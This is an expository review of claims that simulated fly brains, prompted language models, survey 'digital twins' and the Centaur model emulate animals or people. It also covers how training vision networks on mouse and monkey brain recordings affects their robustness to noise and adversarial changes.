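Eon explained in a technical post on 10 March that it had combined three existing models. The brain is the spiking network of Shiu and colleagues, whose first author, Philip Shiu, now heads engineering at Eon. The visual system is Flyvis. The body is NeuroMechFly, a three-dimensional model developed at the Swiss university EPFL and shaped from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 independent joints, and a physics program called MuJoCo calculates how they move and what happens when a foot touches the ground. NeuroMechFly also includes controllers, which are programs that turn a command such as "walk forwards" into movements of the individual legs.

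Every 15 milliseconds, the brain model receives new sensory input and the body receives new commands. Eon Systems concedes that this may be too slow for some behaviours. The links in the loop differ a good deal in how much biology they contain:

| Link | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World to senses | Sugar or "virtual dust" activates taste or touch neurons | The neurons' roles are measured, but Eon chose their firing rates by hand |
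| Eyes to brain | Flyvis predicts the activity of visual neurons, and a program copies it into the brain model | Measured wiring with fitted physiology, joined by an engineered link |
| Through the brain | Activity spreads from neuron to neuron | Measured wiring, predicted signs and assumed physiology |
| Brain to command | A program reads a few neurons and sets speed, turning, grooming or feeding | The neurons' roles are measured, but Eon chose the conversion by hand |
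| Command to movement | Controllers move the joints | Engineered |
| Movement to world | MuJoCo updates the fly's position, which changes what it senses | Measured body shape, with simplified mechanics |

In Eon's simulation, very few neurons connect the brain to the body. The neurons DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, a group of antennal descending neurons starts grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 starts feeding. A real fly uses far more descending neurons, many of which act in groups. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for predicting where the fly goes, but Eon leaves out the nerve cord, where a real fly coordinates its legs.

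The hand-made links can also hide mistakes in the brain model. When Minnick and colleagues let the wiring alone drive the legs, stimulating DNa02 turned their simulated fly the wrong way. Eon's program uses a fixed rule to convert DNa02 activity into a turn, so this kind of error would not appear in its video.

Vision hardly affects what the simulated fly does, so Eon calls the activity of the visual neurons somewhat "decorative". In the brain model, neurons that detect looming objects activate the neurons for escape, but Eon had not yet connected the escape neurons to an escape movement.

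Accounts differ on whether Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts a neural network to make high-scoring ones more likely. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used it to join the parts. Eon's own post lists reinforcement learning as one way to link a brain model to a body, but says Eon set these links by hand. The training it describes was for the controllers, which learned to imitate the movements of real flies. Reinforcement learning is one way to do this, which may explain the confusion, but the post does not name the algorithm. Eon is the better source on its own system, although outsiders could not check its account because it had not released the code.

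One amateur programmer tried to rebuild the demonstration using Eon's description, an earlier public version of the brain model, and NeuroMechFly. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how the programmer first believed that the fly walked because it sensed sugar, when in fact the program was directly stimulating P9, a neuron that triggers forward walking. The programmer thinks Eon did the same, but this is unconfirmed because Eon's post does not mention P9. The programmer also tried and failed to reproduce grooming. Stimulating the antennal touch neurons made the front legs flail, probably because of how the programmer had calculated the legs' positions. The brain model's signals produce movement that looks like grooming only when a controller already contains the right movements.

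### Upload, partial upload or embodied model

Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Andregg as writing, "This is, in our view, a real uploaded animal." In an announcement that Human Progress reposted, Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described the fly's behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The technical post is far more cautious, describing the fly as a work in progress and warning readers not to treat it as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

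Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, made some of the sharpest criticisms. He said he had advised the company not to announce an upload without "damn good evidence", and that it had ignored him. In a longer statement, he accused Eon of trying to take credit for a future achievement. He believes neuroscientists will eventually upload a fly, but only after they have measured how each type of neuron and synapse behaves.

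The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, objected that the body makes the brain model look better than it is. NeuroMechFly's controllers can already produce walking, so they can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. The environment also helps because, as the foundation points out in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the fly meets one task at a time, and there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A program with three rules (groom when dusty, feed when touching sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food) might produce much the same video.

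The foundation also says that the glowing neurons in the video come from flyvis, while Shiu's network sends the commands to the body. If so, the glowing neurons do not show the activity that moves the fly. Flyvis does not represent any individual's brain either.

Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, who helped to create flyvis, told The Transmitter that any random network might make NeuroMechFly walk if connected in the same way. Without more details from Eon, he said, nobody could tell whether its fly was more accurate than that. A rewired control would test this, but Eon had not reported one. It would be more informative about how the fly chooses between behaviours than about walking, which the controllers supply in any case. Shiu and colleagues had already found that shuffling the weights almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9, so at least the decision to feed probably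 depends on the measured wiring.

Shiu partly agreed with the critics. He told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model". "Embodied model" is the better name because Eon did not train its brain model on recordings from any animal.

Andregg defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading has different levels. Another adviser to Eon called the fly a "partial upload" and argued that it was impressive for such simple model neurons to reproduce any behaviour. The adviser considered this weak evidence that researchers can infer from the wiring much of what an emulation needs.

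That last argument is somewhat convincing, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from the 2024 tests of the brain model alone. Attaching a body that could already walk adds very little evidence. And if a simplified network with measured wiring counts as a "partial upload", then so do Shiu's original model and flyvis, although neither team described its work that way.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

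Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group released *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). Its deliberately absurd model, a worm's brain connected to a fly's body, also walked. The group had started the project the previous December but hurried to finish the preprint when Eon's video appeared.

The brain was a simulation of all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, with connection weights based on synapse counts and signs on each neuron's transmitter. The body was a different fly model from the one Eon used. At each step, 148 sensors measured the fly's leg and body angles and how fast they were changing. The program mixed these readings in random proportions and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether those neurons normally detect touch or chemicals. Activity then spread through the worm's wiring to its 140 motor neurons.

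A separate artificial network, the decoder, compressed the activity of the motor neurons into 16 numbers and turned these into forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs. Brunton and colleagues trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, scoring it higher when the legs more closely followed recordings of real walking flies. They did not change the worm's wiring or the random sensory links.

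The simulated fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs and move by wriggling, so the worm's wiring cannot contain instructions for a fly's gait. The decoder had learned the gait from the recordings, and it needed only varied activity that tracked the legs' positions. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour without reproducing its biology.

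They also state that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, but they did not test this. The journal *eLife* published the study with its peer reviews in August 2026 and rated the evidence for its main point as solid. One reviewer still asked for this comparison, using a random network or a shuffled connectome. Two reviewers suggested that the worm's wiring might contribute something, because worms crawl with a regular rhythm that the decoder may have used for walking. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in the simulated neurons to sensory signals from the stepping legs, which makes a contribution from the wiring less likely, but a shuffled connectome would be a better test.

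It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond walking. Many different circuits can produce the rhythm of walking, but a worm's connectome might fail if the fly had to navigate by sight or remember which way it was facing. One reviewer expected such tasks to be harder. The same reviewer asked how anyone would have recognised the model as meaningless without knowing that the brain came from a worm. The realistic walking would not have revealed the problem, and the simulated neural activity would have done so only if someone had compared it with recordings from living animals.

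The sphinx's decoder learned to use whatever activity the worm's network produced, whereas Eon read out particular neurons whose roles experimenters had already established. Eon's method would not work with a worm's brain, which lacks fly neurons such as DNa02. In both models, the walking comes from outside the connectome, from a trained decoder in the sphinx and from ready-made controllers in Eon's fly. The sphinx therefore shows that realistic walking is not evidence for either brain model, but it does not show that Eon's brain model contributes nothing to the choice between walking, grooming and feeding.

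### Flies in video games

The publication of the male fly's connectome on 3 September 2026 led to many amateur demonstrations, which AI coding tools had made much easier to build. According to Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, one participant said the aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do", and within two weeks people had connected the simulated fly to video games, a parking car and a Rubik's Cube.

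The best documented example is DOOMFLY, by Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Oklahoma. It links the connectome to the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game supplies brightness signals to 3,335 of the fly's photoreceptors and colour signals to 811 others. Activity spreads through a network of about 166,700 neurons, and the program translates that activity into moving, turning and shooting.

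When the player's character is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, this changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections onto MBON11, an output neuron of the mushroom body. The method is similar to the learning rules that Minnick and colleagues and Asis used for smells.

DOOMFLY runs a loop from screen to action and back, but there is no evidence that it learns, as Wormuth himself warned. An earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reported that the character still could not survive after thousands of rounds. It has killed an enemy, but Wormuth doubts that the fly has learned the point of the game is to kill enemies. A higher score would not prove learning either, because Wormuth also had to choose how neural activity maps onto the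 controls. To show that the wiring matters, he would need to run the same program with a rewired network, and again with frames that do not match the game.

Other projects were plainly jokes. In *Super Mario 64*, developer Jessica Paquette's fly made Mario repeatedly take off and hit a wall. She wrote the program entirely with an AI model, "just for fun", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used the network's activity to steer a virtual fly through *Minecraft* and displayed the network's spikes on the screen.

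Mineault examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most do not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played *Beat Saber*, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, had trained so heavily on one track that it could not play others. It made little use of what it saw, so it had in effect memorised a sequence of movements.

In other projects, a flexible trained network connects the connectome to the game, and that network can learn the task on its own, as the sphinx's decoder did. Some developers instead train the connectome's connection strengths by gradient descent, so those strengths no longer come from the fly. Mineault still enjoyed the projects and thinks some real science may come out of them.

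### Evidence for an emulation

Carboncopies argues that an emulation should be judged by how closely its internal activity matches the animal's, and that completing a task is not enough. Researchers could record identified neurons in flies as they walk, feed and rest, then compare the recordings with the activity of the same neurons in the model. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, the differences should be no larger than those between repeated trials on one animal. Eon's fly would fail this test at rest, because no neuron in Shiu's model fires until someone stimulates the model.

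Some of the necessary tests look at neural activity that a video of behaviour would not show. For example, an emulation's compass circuit should track the fly's heading without a special rule. Other tests look at internal state. A hungry fly responds differently to a drop of sugar than a well-fed one does, but Eon's fly has no hunger and does not learn.

The movements would also have to come from the model's own nervous system. That requires a nerve cord and realistic muscles in place of controllers that contain the finished gait. Models of the nerve cord can already generate a walking rhythm, so this is a plausible next step. Researchers would then have to show that a rewired brain and a short list of rules both do worse when given the same body and the same links to it. The model could still fit by chance, so it should also predict what happens when experimenters silence particular neurons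 in real flies. Shiu and colleagues made such predictions for feeding and grooming, but an emulation would have to succeed across most of what a fly does, including in situations not used to tune it.

The builders would have to show that the result preserves something particular to one animal before calling it an upload. They could teach a fly to avoid an odour, map its brain and run the model. The simulated fly should then avoid that odour but not others, and a model of an untrained fly should not avoid it. Shiu's network gives every synapse the same strength, so it could hold such a memory only if learning had changed the number of synapses. Nobody recorded the activity of FlyWire's fly before its brain was imaged, so nobody can now check how closely Eon's model resembles that individual.

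## Language models as imitations of human minds

Language models learn from text, without neural recordings or wiring maps, yet some writers regard them as low-fidelity emulations of human minds. They argue that a network that predicts the next word well must have modelled some of what people know, believe and want, because people wrote nearly all of the text and what they write next depends on these things. But an emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour, so the argument works only if good prediction requires something like the thought processes that produced the text.

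### Simulators and predictors

The best-known version of this idea is in *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous AI researcher janus. Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* (2023) explains that the essay compares a language model to the laws of physics, because the model determines how texts play out just as physics determines how events play out. On this view the model can produce all of the people whose words it continues, but is not itself any of them.

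Alexander retells a story in which a user asked an early model a question and got a poor answer. When the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, the answer improved. The model had been continuing a text that contained a question, and many such texts continue with a poor answer. Schons had earlier expressed a related idea, describing language models as successful brain simulations.

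Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The author only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factorise 8,633 to predict what follows. The two tasks require different calculations, and Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if training on prediction led a model to think as people do.

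His example shows that a perfect predictor would need abilities the writer lacked, but actual models may still represent part of the writer's mind, since the easiest way to predict an angry letter may well be to represent what the writer is angry about. In a later essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander argues that "next-token predictor" describes the task that shaped a system, not how the system works inside. He thinks human brains also learn by predicting, with the next sensation in place of the next token.

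Two versions of the mouse digital twin predicted neurons' responses about equally well but computed their features differently. Similarly, a person and a language model that write the same sentence could produce it by different mechanisms.

### From many authors to one person

In pretraining, a network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The network does better if it can infer from the words so far what kind of author is writing. An ideal predictor would average over the kinds of author, a, in its training data:

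p(next | text) = Σ p(a | text) · p(next | a, text)

Suppose half the authors would answer "yes" to some question 90 per cent of the time, and the other half 20 per cent of the time. Without further information, the best prediction is a 55 per cent chance of "yes". If the preceding text is four times as likely to come from the first group, the probability that its author belongs to that group rises to 80 per cent, and the predicted chance of "yes" rises to 76 per cent. Real networks contain no explicit list of authors, so they only approximate this ideal calculation.

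Companies then train the model further on example conversations and human ratings until it reliably writes as one helpful assistant. Alexander treats this assistant as a character the model plays, which would make the assistant's descriptions of itself part of the role.

To make a model imitate a particular person, researchers put an interview with that person, or the person's past answers, into the prompt and instruct the model to answer as that person would. This changes the model's input but not its parameters. When the prompt contains nothing relevant to a question, the model relies on what it has learned about similar people, or answers as it would in its default role as an assistant.

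### Agents built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, following a script sociologists had written for another project. The researchers gave a language model each full transcript and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

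People often change their answers between two surveys, so the team reported *normalized accuracy*:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the model matches / share the person repeats two weeks later

A model's normalized accuracy is the share of a person's answers that it matches, divided by the share that the person repeats two weeks later. The models matched 68.85 per cent of answers, the participants repeated 81.25 per cent, and the average normalized accuracy was 0.85. Models that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

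Normalized accuracy resembles the normalized correlation used for mouse neurons, but a model's accuracy can exceed the person's own consistency. If someone answers a question "yes" 90 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, two of their answers agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always answers "yes" matches 90 per cent of their answers, which gives it a normalized accuracy of 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82).

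The score also needs a baseline, because a model can match many answers without knowing anything about the individual. A 2026 revision of the study, which reran the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, supplies one. The last column below divides each figure by the participants' own consistency:

| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
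| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The interview therefore closes about half the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency. Some of this gain comes from looking up facts. In the interviews, participants directly answer about one GSS question in ten, and they say enough to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

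Interviews did not help the model predict what people do with money. In five economic games with real stakes, no version of the simulation predicted participants' choices better than the average choice did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. After the study was designed and the data collected, three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops simulations of this kind.

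*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, calls the original result the strongest evidence so far that a model can resemble a specific person. It also notes that the test was narrow, since nobody checked whether friends or relatives could tell the agent from the person in conversation, or whether the resemblance would last.

### Twins of survey respondents

Market researchers use "digital twin" to mean a language model given one person's survey answers, but no brain data. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains answers for building twins of more than 2,000 people, each of whom answered over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. In the dataset's first test, the twins were 72 per cent accurate, which is 88 per cent of the respondents' own consistency. The test did not compare the twins with simpler models, and the twins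 reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same respondents back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a particular article. They then put the same questions to the twins, which ran on GPT-4.1. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

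If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated, for each outcome, how well the twins' answers correlated with the answers of the people they represented:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
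| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the twin hundreds of a person's answers made it no more accurate than giving it only demographics. The difference between 0.746 and 0.748 could easily be chance. The answers did improve the correlation, and Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. A twin given all the answers might predict 3 and 5, which is still wrong by one point each time but puts the two people in the right order. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation between people.

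The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people the twins represented. One possible reason is that the model averages over kinds of author. If personal information raises the chance of "yes" from 55 to 76 per cent for one respondent and from 55 to 60 per cent for another, a model that gives the most likely answer will answer "yes" for both.

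The twins' averages were also off, though accurate averages would have been useful even if individual predictions were poor. They differed from the human averages by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from surveying only ten people. Adding more twins would not reduce the error the way surveying more people does, because many of the twins' errors point in the same direction. For example, the twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than people did and answered factual questions correctly more often.

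The digital twins also seem to have benefited from published research. They showed the default effect, people's tendency to stick with a preselected option, strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The classic result was probably in the model's training data.

Park and colleagues' revision is more favourable, partly because its test is easier. Their model was given a participant's answers to other GSS questions, or an interview on related subjects, whereas Peng and colleagues tested theirs on entirely new studies. The revision also shows that richer information can reduce the distortions. The spread of the simulated answers was 70 per cent of the human spread with demographics alone and 87 per cent with interviews and surveys. The richer simulations also agreed with the person more often than with a generic simulation (73 per cent against 64), while those with demographics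 alone agreed more often with the generic simulation. But the richer simulations still exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments, typically by a factor of about five.

For some purposes it may be better to simulate groups directly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a group's answers divide between the options, without using any individual's records. On opinion surveys it got the direction of differences between groups right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5 per cent of the simulated answers would have had to move to another option to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group would have required moving 5.6 per cent, so the gain was small.

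### Centaur and Psych-101

Psychology experiments record people's individual decisions, whereas surveys mostly ask people about themselves. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on such experimental records. They transcribed 160 experiments into text, including the instructions, each participant's choices and any feedback. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, many of them in tasks where participants learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward.

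The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They left its original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. They trained the new parameters to predict the participants' responses, ignoring errors on the rest of the text. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

For participants left out of training, Centaur's average −log p was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks. In terms of probability, Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a 64 per cent chance, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur because it can adapt to each participant's earlier choices, whereas the psychologists' models used one set of parameters for everyone.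 Researchers normally fit those models to each person.

Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments left out of training. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar decision task with magic carpets, another added a third option to a two-option task, and the last tested logical reasoning, which Psych-101 does not cover. Centaur also did better than the psychologists' models on the first two, but the team had no suitable model to compare it with on the last.

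Binz and colleagues also report that training Centaur on behaviour, without any brain data, made its internal activity match brain activity better. For 94 people who had played the carpet task or an abstract version of it in an fMRI scanner, a regression on Centaur's internal activity predicted the average activity of brain regions better than one on Llama's. The improvement was much smaller for five people reading sentences. It was barely statistically significant across all layers together and not significant in any single layer. A regression can succeed because the model and the brain both represent the same information, such as which option was last rewarded, even if they compute it in different ways.

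### Objections to Centaur

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one option pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right on most trials. But if the model made the choices itself, it would stay with the first option after the swap, while people switch within several trials.

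The researchers therefore ran Centaur on its own choices. After the swap it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama predicted individual choices less well but switched more realistically. The comparison data for this task came from a simulated learner, not from people. The team also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, in which people have to discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people do.

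The two groups disagree about a third task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur, when it made its own choices, earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of choices left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. Both findings could be correct, because a model can match people's total earnings while distributing its exploration differently.

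In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the instructions on four tasks where Centaur had predicted people's choices especially well. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with one to always output the letter J, Centaur still predicted those choices better than the psychologists' models did. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns instead of understanding the task.

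The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the transcript still showed a participant choosing other letters, and a good predictor should expect that participant to keep ignoring the instruction. A better test removes everything except the sequence of choices, and Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks in that test. It probably exploited people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices, which a model can learn without understanding the task. Centaur did significantly worse under all of these changes than with the original text, so it uses the instructions to some extent.

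Other tests looked for human limitations. A model that had copied the process behind human memory should also have copied its limits. But Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics found it could recall more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed.

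Two papers object more generally to inferring a process from behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably learn any sufficiently regular data, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based only on outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not. Binz and colleagues had shown that Centaur predicts people's moves in economic games better than an artificial player's (64 per cent compared with 35). This shows that training made Centaur specific to people, but not that it works the way they do.

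Namazova and colleagues do not think a simulator needs the right mechanism. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and biologists still find it useful. Similarly, *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using models such as Centaur to generate data for trying out theories, provided that researchers keep checking the models against people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) did this in fifty experiments, each with 25 simulated participants, and then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with people. According to its subtitle, such theories can generalise to humans. Centaur is less useful for imitating particular individuals. Psych-101 contains little information about participants' age or personality, and when Peng and colleagues built respondent twins on Centaur, the twins did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

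### Comparison with models built from brain data

Behavioural emulation uses much less information about an individual than brain-based models do. A 6,500-word interview leaves out most of what a person remembers, and the model fills the gaps with what is typical of similar people. A connectome contains millions of details about one fly, but nobody has shown that a model built from it resembles that fly. The mouse digital twin has the best evidence of individual likeness, because experimenters tested its predictions against the same neurons in the same animal, though only for responses to video.

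The models also differ in which causes an experimenter can test. Researchers can silence the same neuron in a connectome model and in a fly. They can also switch off parts of a language model, but no part corresponds to a particular neuron in a person, so they can't run a matching experiment. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* compares pretrained models to mice or flies because neuroscientists did not design their mechanisms and have to discover them. Researchers can still test external causes, such as the wording of a question, in both the model and people. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the simulations were good at ranking such effects but poor at estimating their size.

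Language models can respond to far more new situations than any brain-based model, since they accept anything a researcher can describe in words. No fly or mouse model could take part in 19 unrelated studies. This breadth can hide failures, because a model may reproduce the published result of a classic experiment that was in its training data. The tests of the mouse twin on artificial patterns rule out this shortcut, because the twin was trained only on natural video.

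Neither the mouse twin nor a prompted language model changes its parameters through experience. A language model can use earlier events as long as they remain in its prompt, and Centaur takes account of rewards during a task this way. But it does not always adjust as a person would, as its failures after the odds swapped show. Some fly models do change their synapses, under learning rules that modellers chose by hand. A fair test of learning in a model of a person would give the person and the model the same new experience and compare how their answers change. Park and colleagues surveyed their participants twice, but used the second survey only to measure consistency.

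## Training AI systems on brain recordings

Centaur was trained only on people's choices, yet its internal activity came to match brain scans more closely. Other researchers instead train AI systems on brain recordings, hoping that the systems will then perform better at ordinary tasks.

Much of this work is on vision, because animals recognise objects in conditions where artificial networks fail. Speckle, blur and *adversarial* changes can all sharply lower a network's accuracy. An adversarial change is a tiny alteration to an image, calculated to make the network give a wrong answer, and people usually don't notice it.

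### Adding a neural term to the loss

An image classifier learns by reducing a task loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. To bring in brain data, researchers add a second term:

L = L_task + λ · L_neural

L_neural measures how much the network's internal activity differs from the brain's, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Training adjusts the same weights to reduce both terms, so it favours features that classify images well and resemble those in the brain.

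One version of L_neural rewards prediction. A simple readout predicts each neuron's response from one of the network's layers, and L_neural is the average squared error. Another version compares similarities. Two images are similar for the brain if they produce similar patterns of activity across the recorded neurons, and similar for the network if they produce similar patterns across its units. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, put both similarities on a scale from −1 to 1 and penalised the difference for each pair of images:

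L_neural = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so a given difference counts for more when the images are nearly identical. If the brain's similarity for two photographs is 0.6 and the network's is 0.2, the penalty is 0.24. Raising the network's similarity to 0.5 reduces the penalty to 0.02. Li and colleagues prefer this version because a readout can compensate for many distortions in the network's features. So a network trained only to predict neurons' responses could do so accurately while organising images quite differently from the brain.

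Researchers also have to make several choices that affect the result:

- The layer. The neural term shapes the chosen layer and those before it, while later layers feel it only indirectly. Li and colleagues let training choose among five layers, and it usually settled on a single early one.
- The weight λ. In the same study, a value of 2 made almost no difference, and robustness to noise rose steadily as λ increased to 32. A high weight can cost some accuracy on clean images.
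- The brain area. Neurons in V1 respond to edges and other simple features. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway in monkeys, respond to more complex shapes and objects.
- The recordings. Raw responses are noisy, so researchers often train on the output of a model fitted to them.

### Experiments with mouse and monkey vision

Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice that viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each. They fitted a small predictive network to each recording, used it to estimate the similarity of every pair among 5,000 of the photographs, and averaged the estimates from eight recordings. They then trained an 18-layer network both to classify small greyscale pictures into ten categories and to match these similarities.

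At the highest level of random noise, the network trained with mouse data classified about 50 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with about 20 per cent for the same network trained without that data. Two controls also helped, but less. One used shuffled mouse similarities, and the other used similarities from an image classifier whose features were reportedly the closest to V1.

For adversarial changes, the team searched for the smallest alteration that would fool each network. The table gives the median size of that alteration, so higher numbers mean a more robust network:

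| Source of the similarities | Largest change to any pixel | Change over the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled mouse data | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Another image classifier | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse data did best, but shuffled data gave about half the improvement on both measures. That half can't come from what the mouse brain represents, because shuffling destroys the link between the similarities and the images.

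The improvement was also small compared with that from *adversarial training*, an existing method in which a network is trained on adversarial images until it classifies them correctly. On the first measure in the table, a network trained this way scored 0.029, more than eight times the score of the network trained with mouse data. In favour of their own method, Li and colleagues note that adversarial training often protects poorly against kinds of change that it did not include. In a later test with more attacks, the mouse data improved robustness on three of four measures of size.

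Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used the prediction version of the neural term. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that viewed about 24,000 greyscale photographs. They trained a network to sort pictures into 200 categories and to predict the neurons' responses from a fairly early layer, which earlier work had found best for predicting V1. They let training adjust the balance between the two tasks instead of fixing λ by hand.

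The team tested the network on 14 kinds of distortion that it had never seen in training, such as noise, blur and fog. For each distortion, they divided the network's accuracy by that of an ordinary network, then averaged the 14 ratios:

| Extra training signal | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Recorded monkey responses | 109% |
| Responses predicted by a model of the monkeys' neurons | 118% |
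| Predicted responses, shuffled between images | 98% |

In this study, shuffling removed the whole benefit, so the result is stronger than the mouse study's. But the network with predicted responses did better on only 9 of the 14 distortions, and it showed no gain on weather effects as a group. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 49 to 46 per cent. Because the score averages ratios, an increase from 5 to 7.5 per cent on a hard distortion counts as much as one from 40 to 60 per cent on an easy one. Safarani and colleagues did not test adversarial changes.

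In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) used recordings from monkey IT instead of V1. They report that matching a network's representations to these recordings made the network more robust to adversarial changes and brought its behaviour closer to people's. The V1 studies did not include a comparison with human behaviour, so the IT result is the most relevant of the three for building networks that recognise objects as people do.

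### Similar gains without brain data

The weak point of these experiments is the choice of controls. Shuffling tests whether the brain data must match the right images, but not whether something much cheaper than a brain recording would work equally well.

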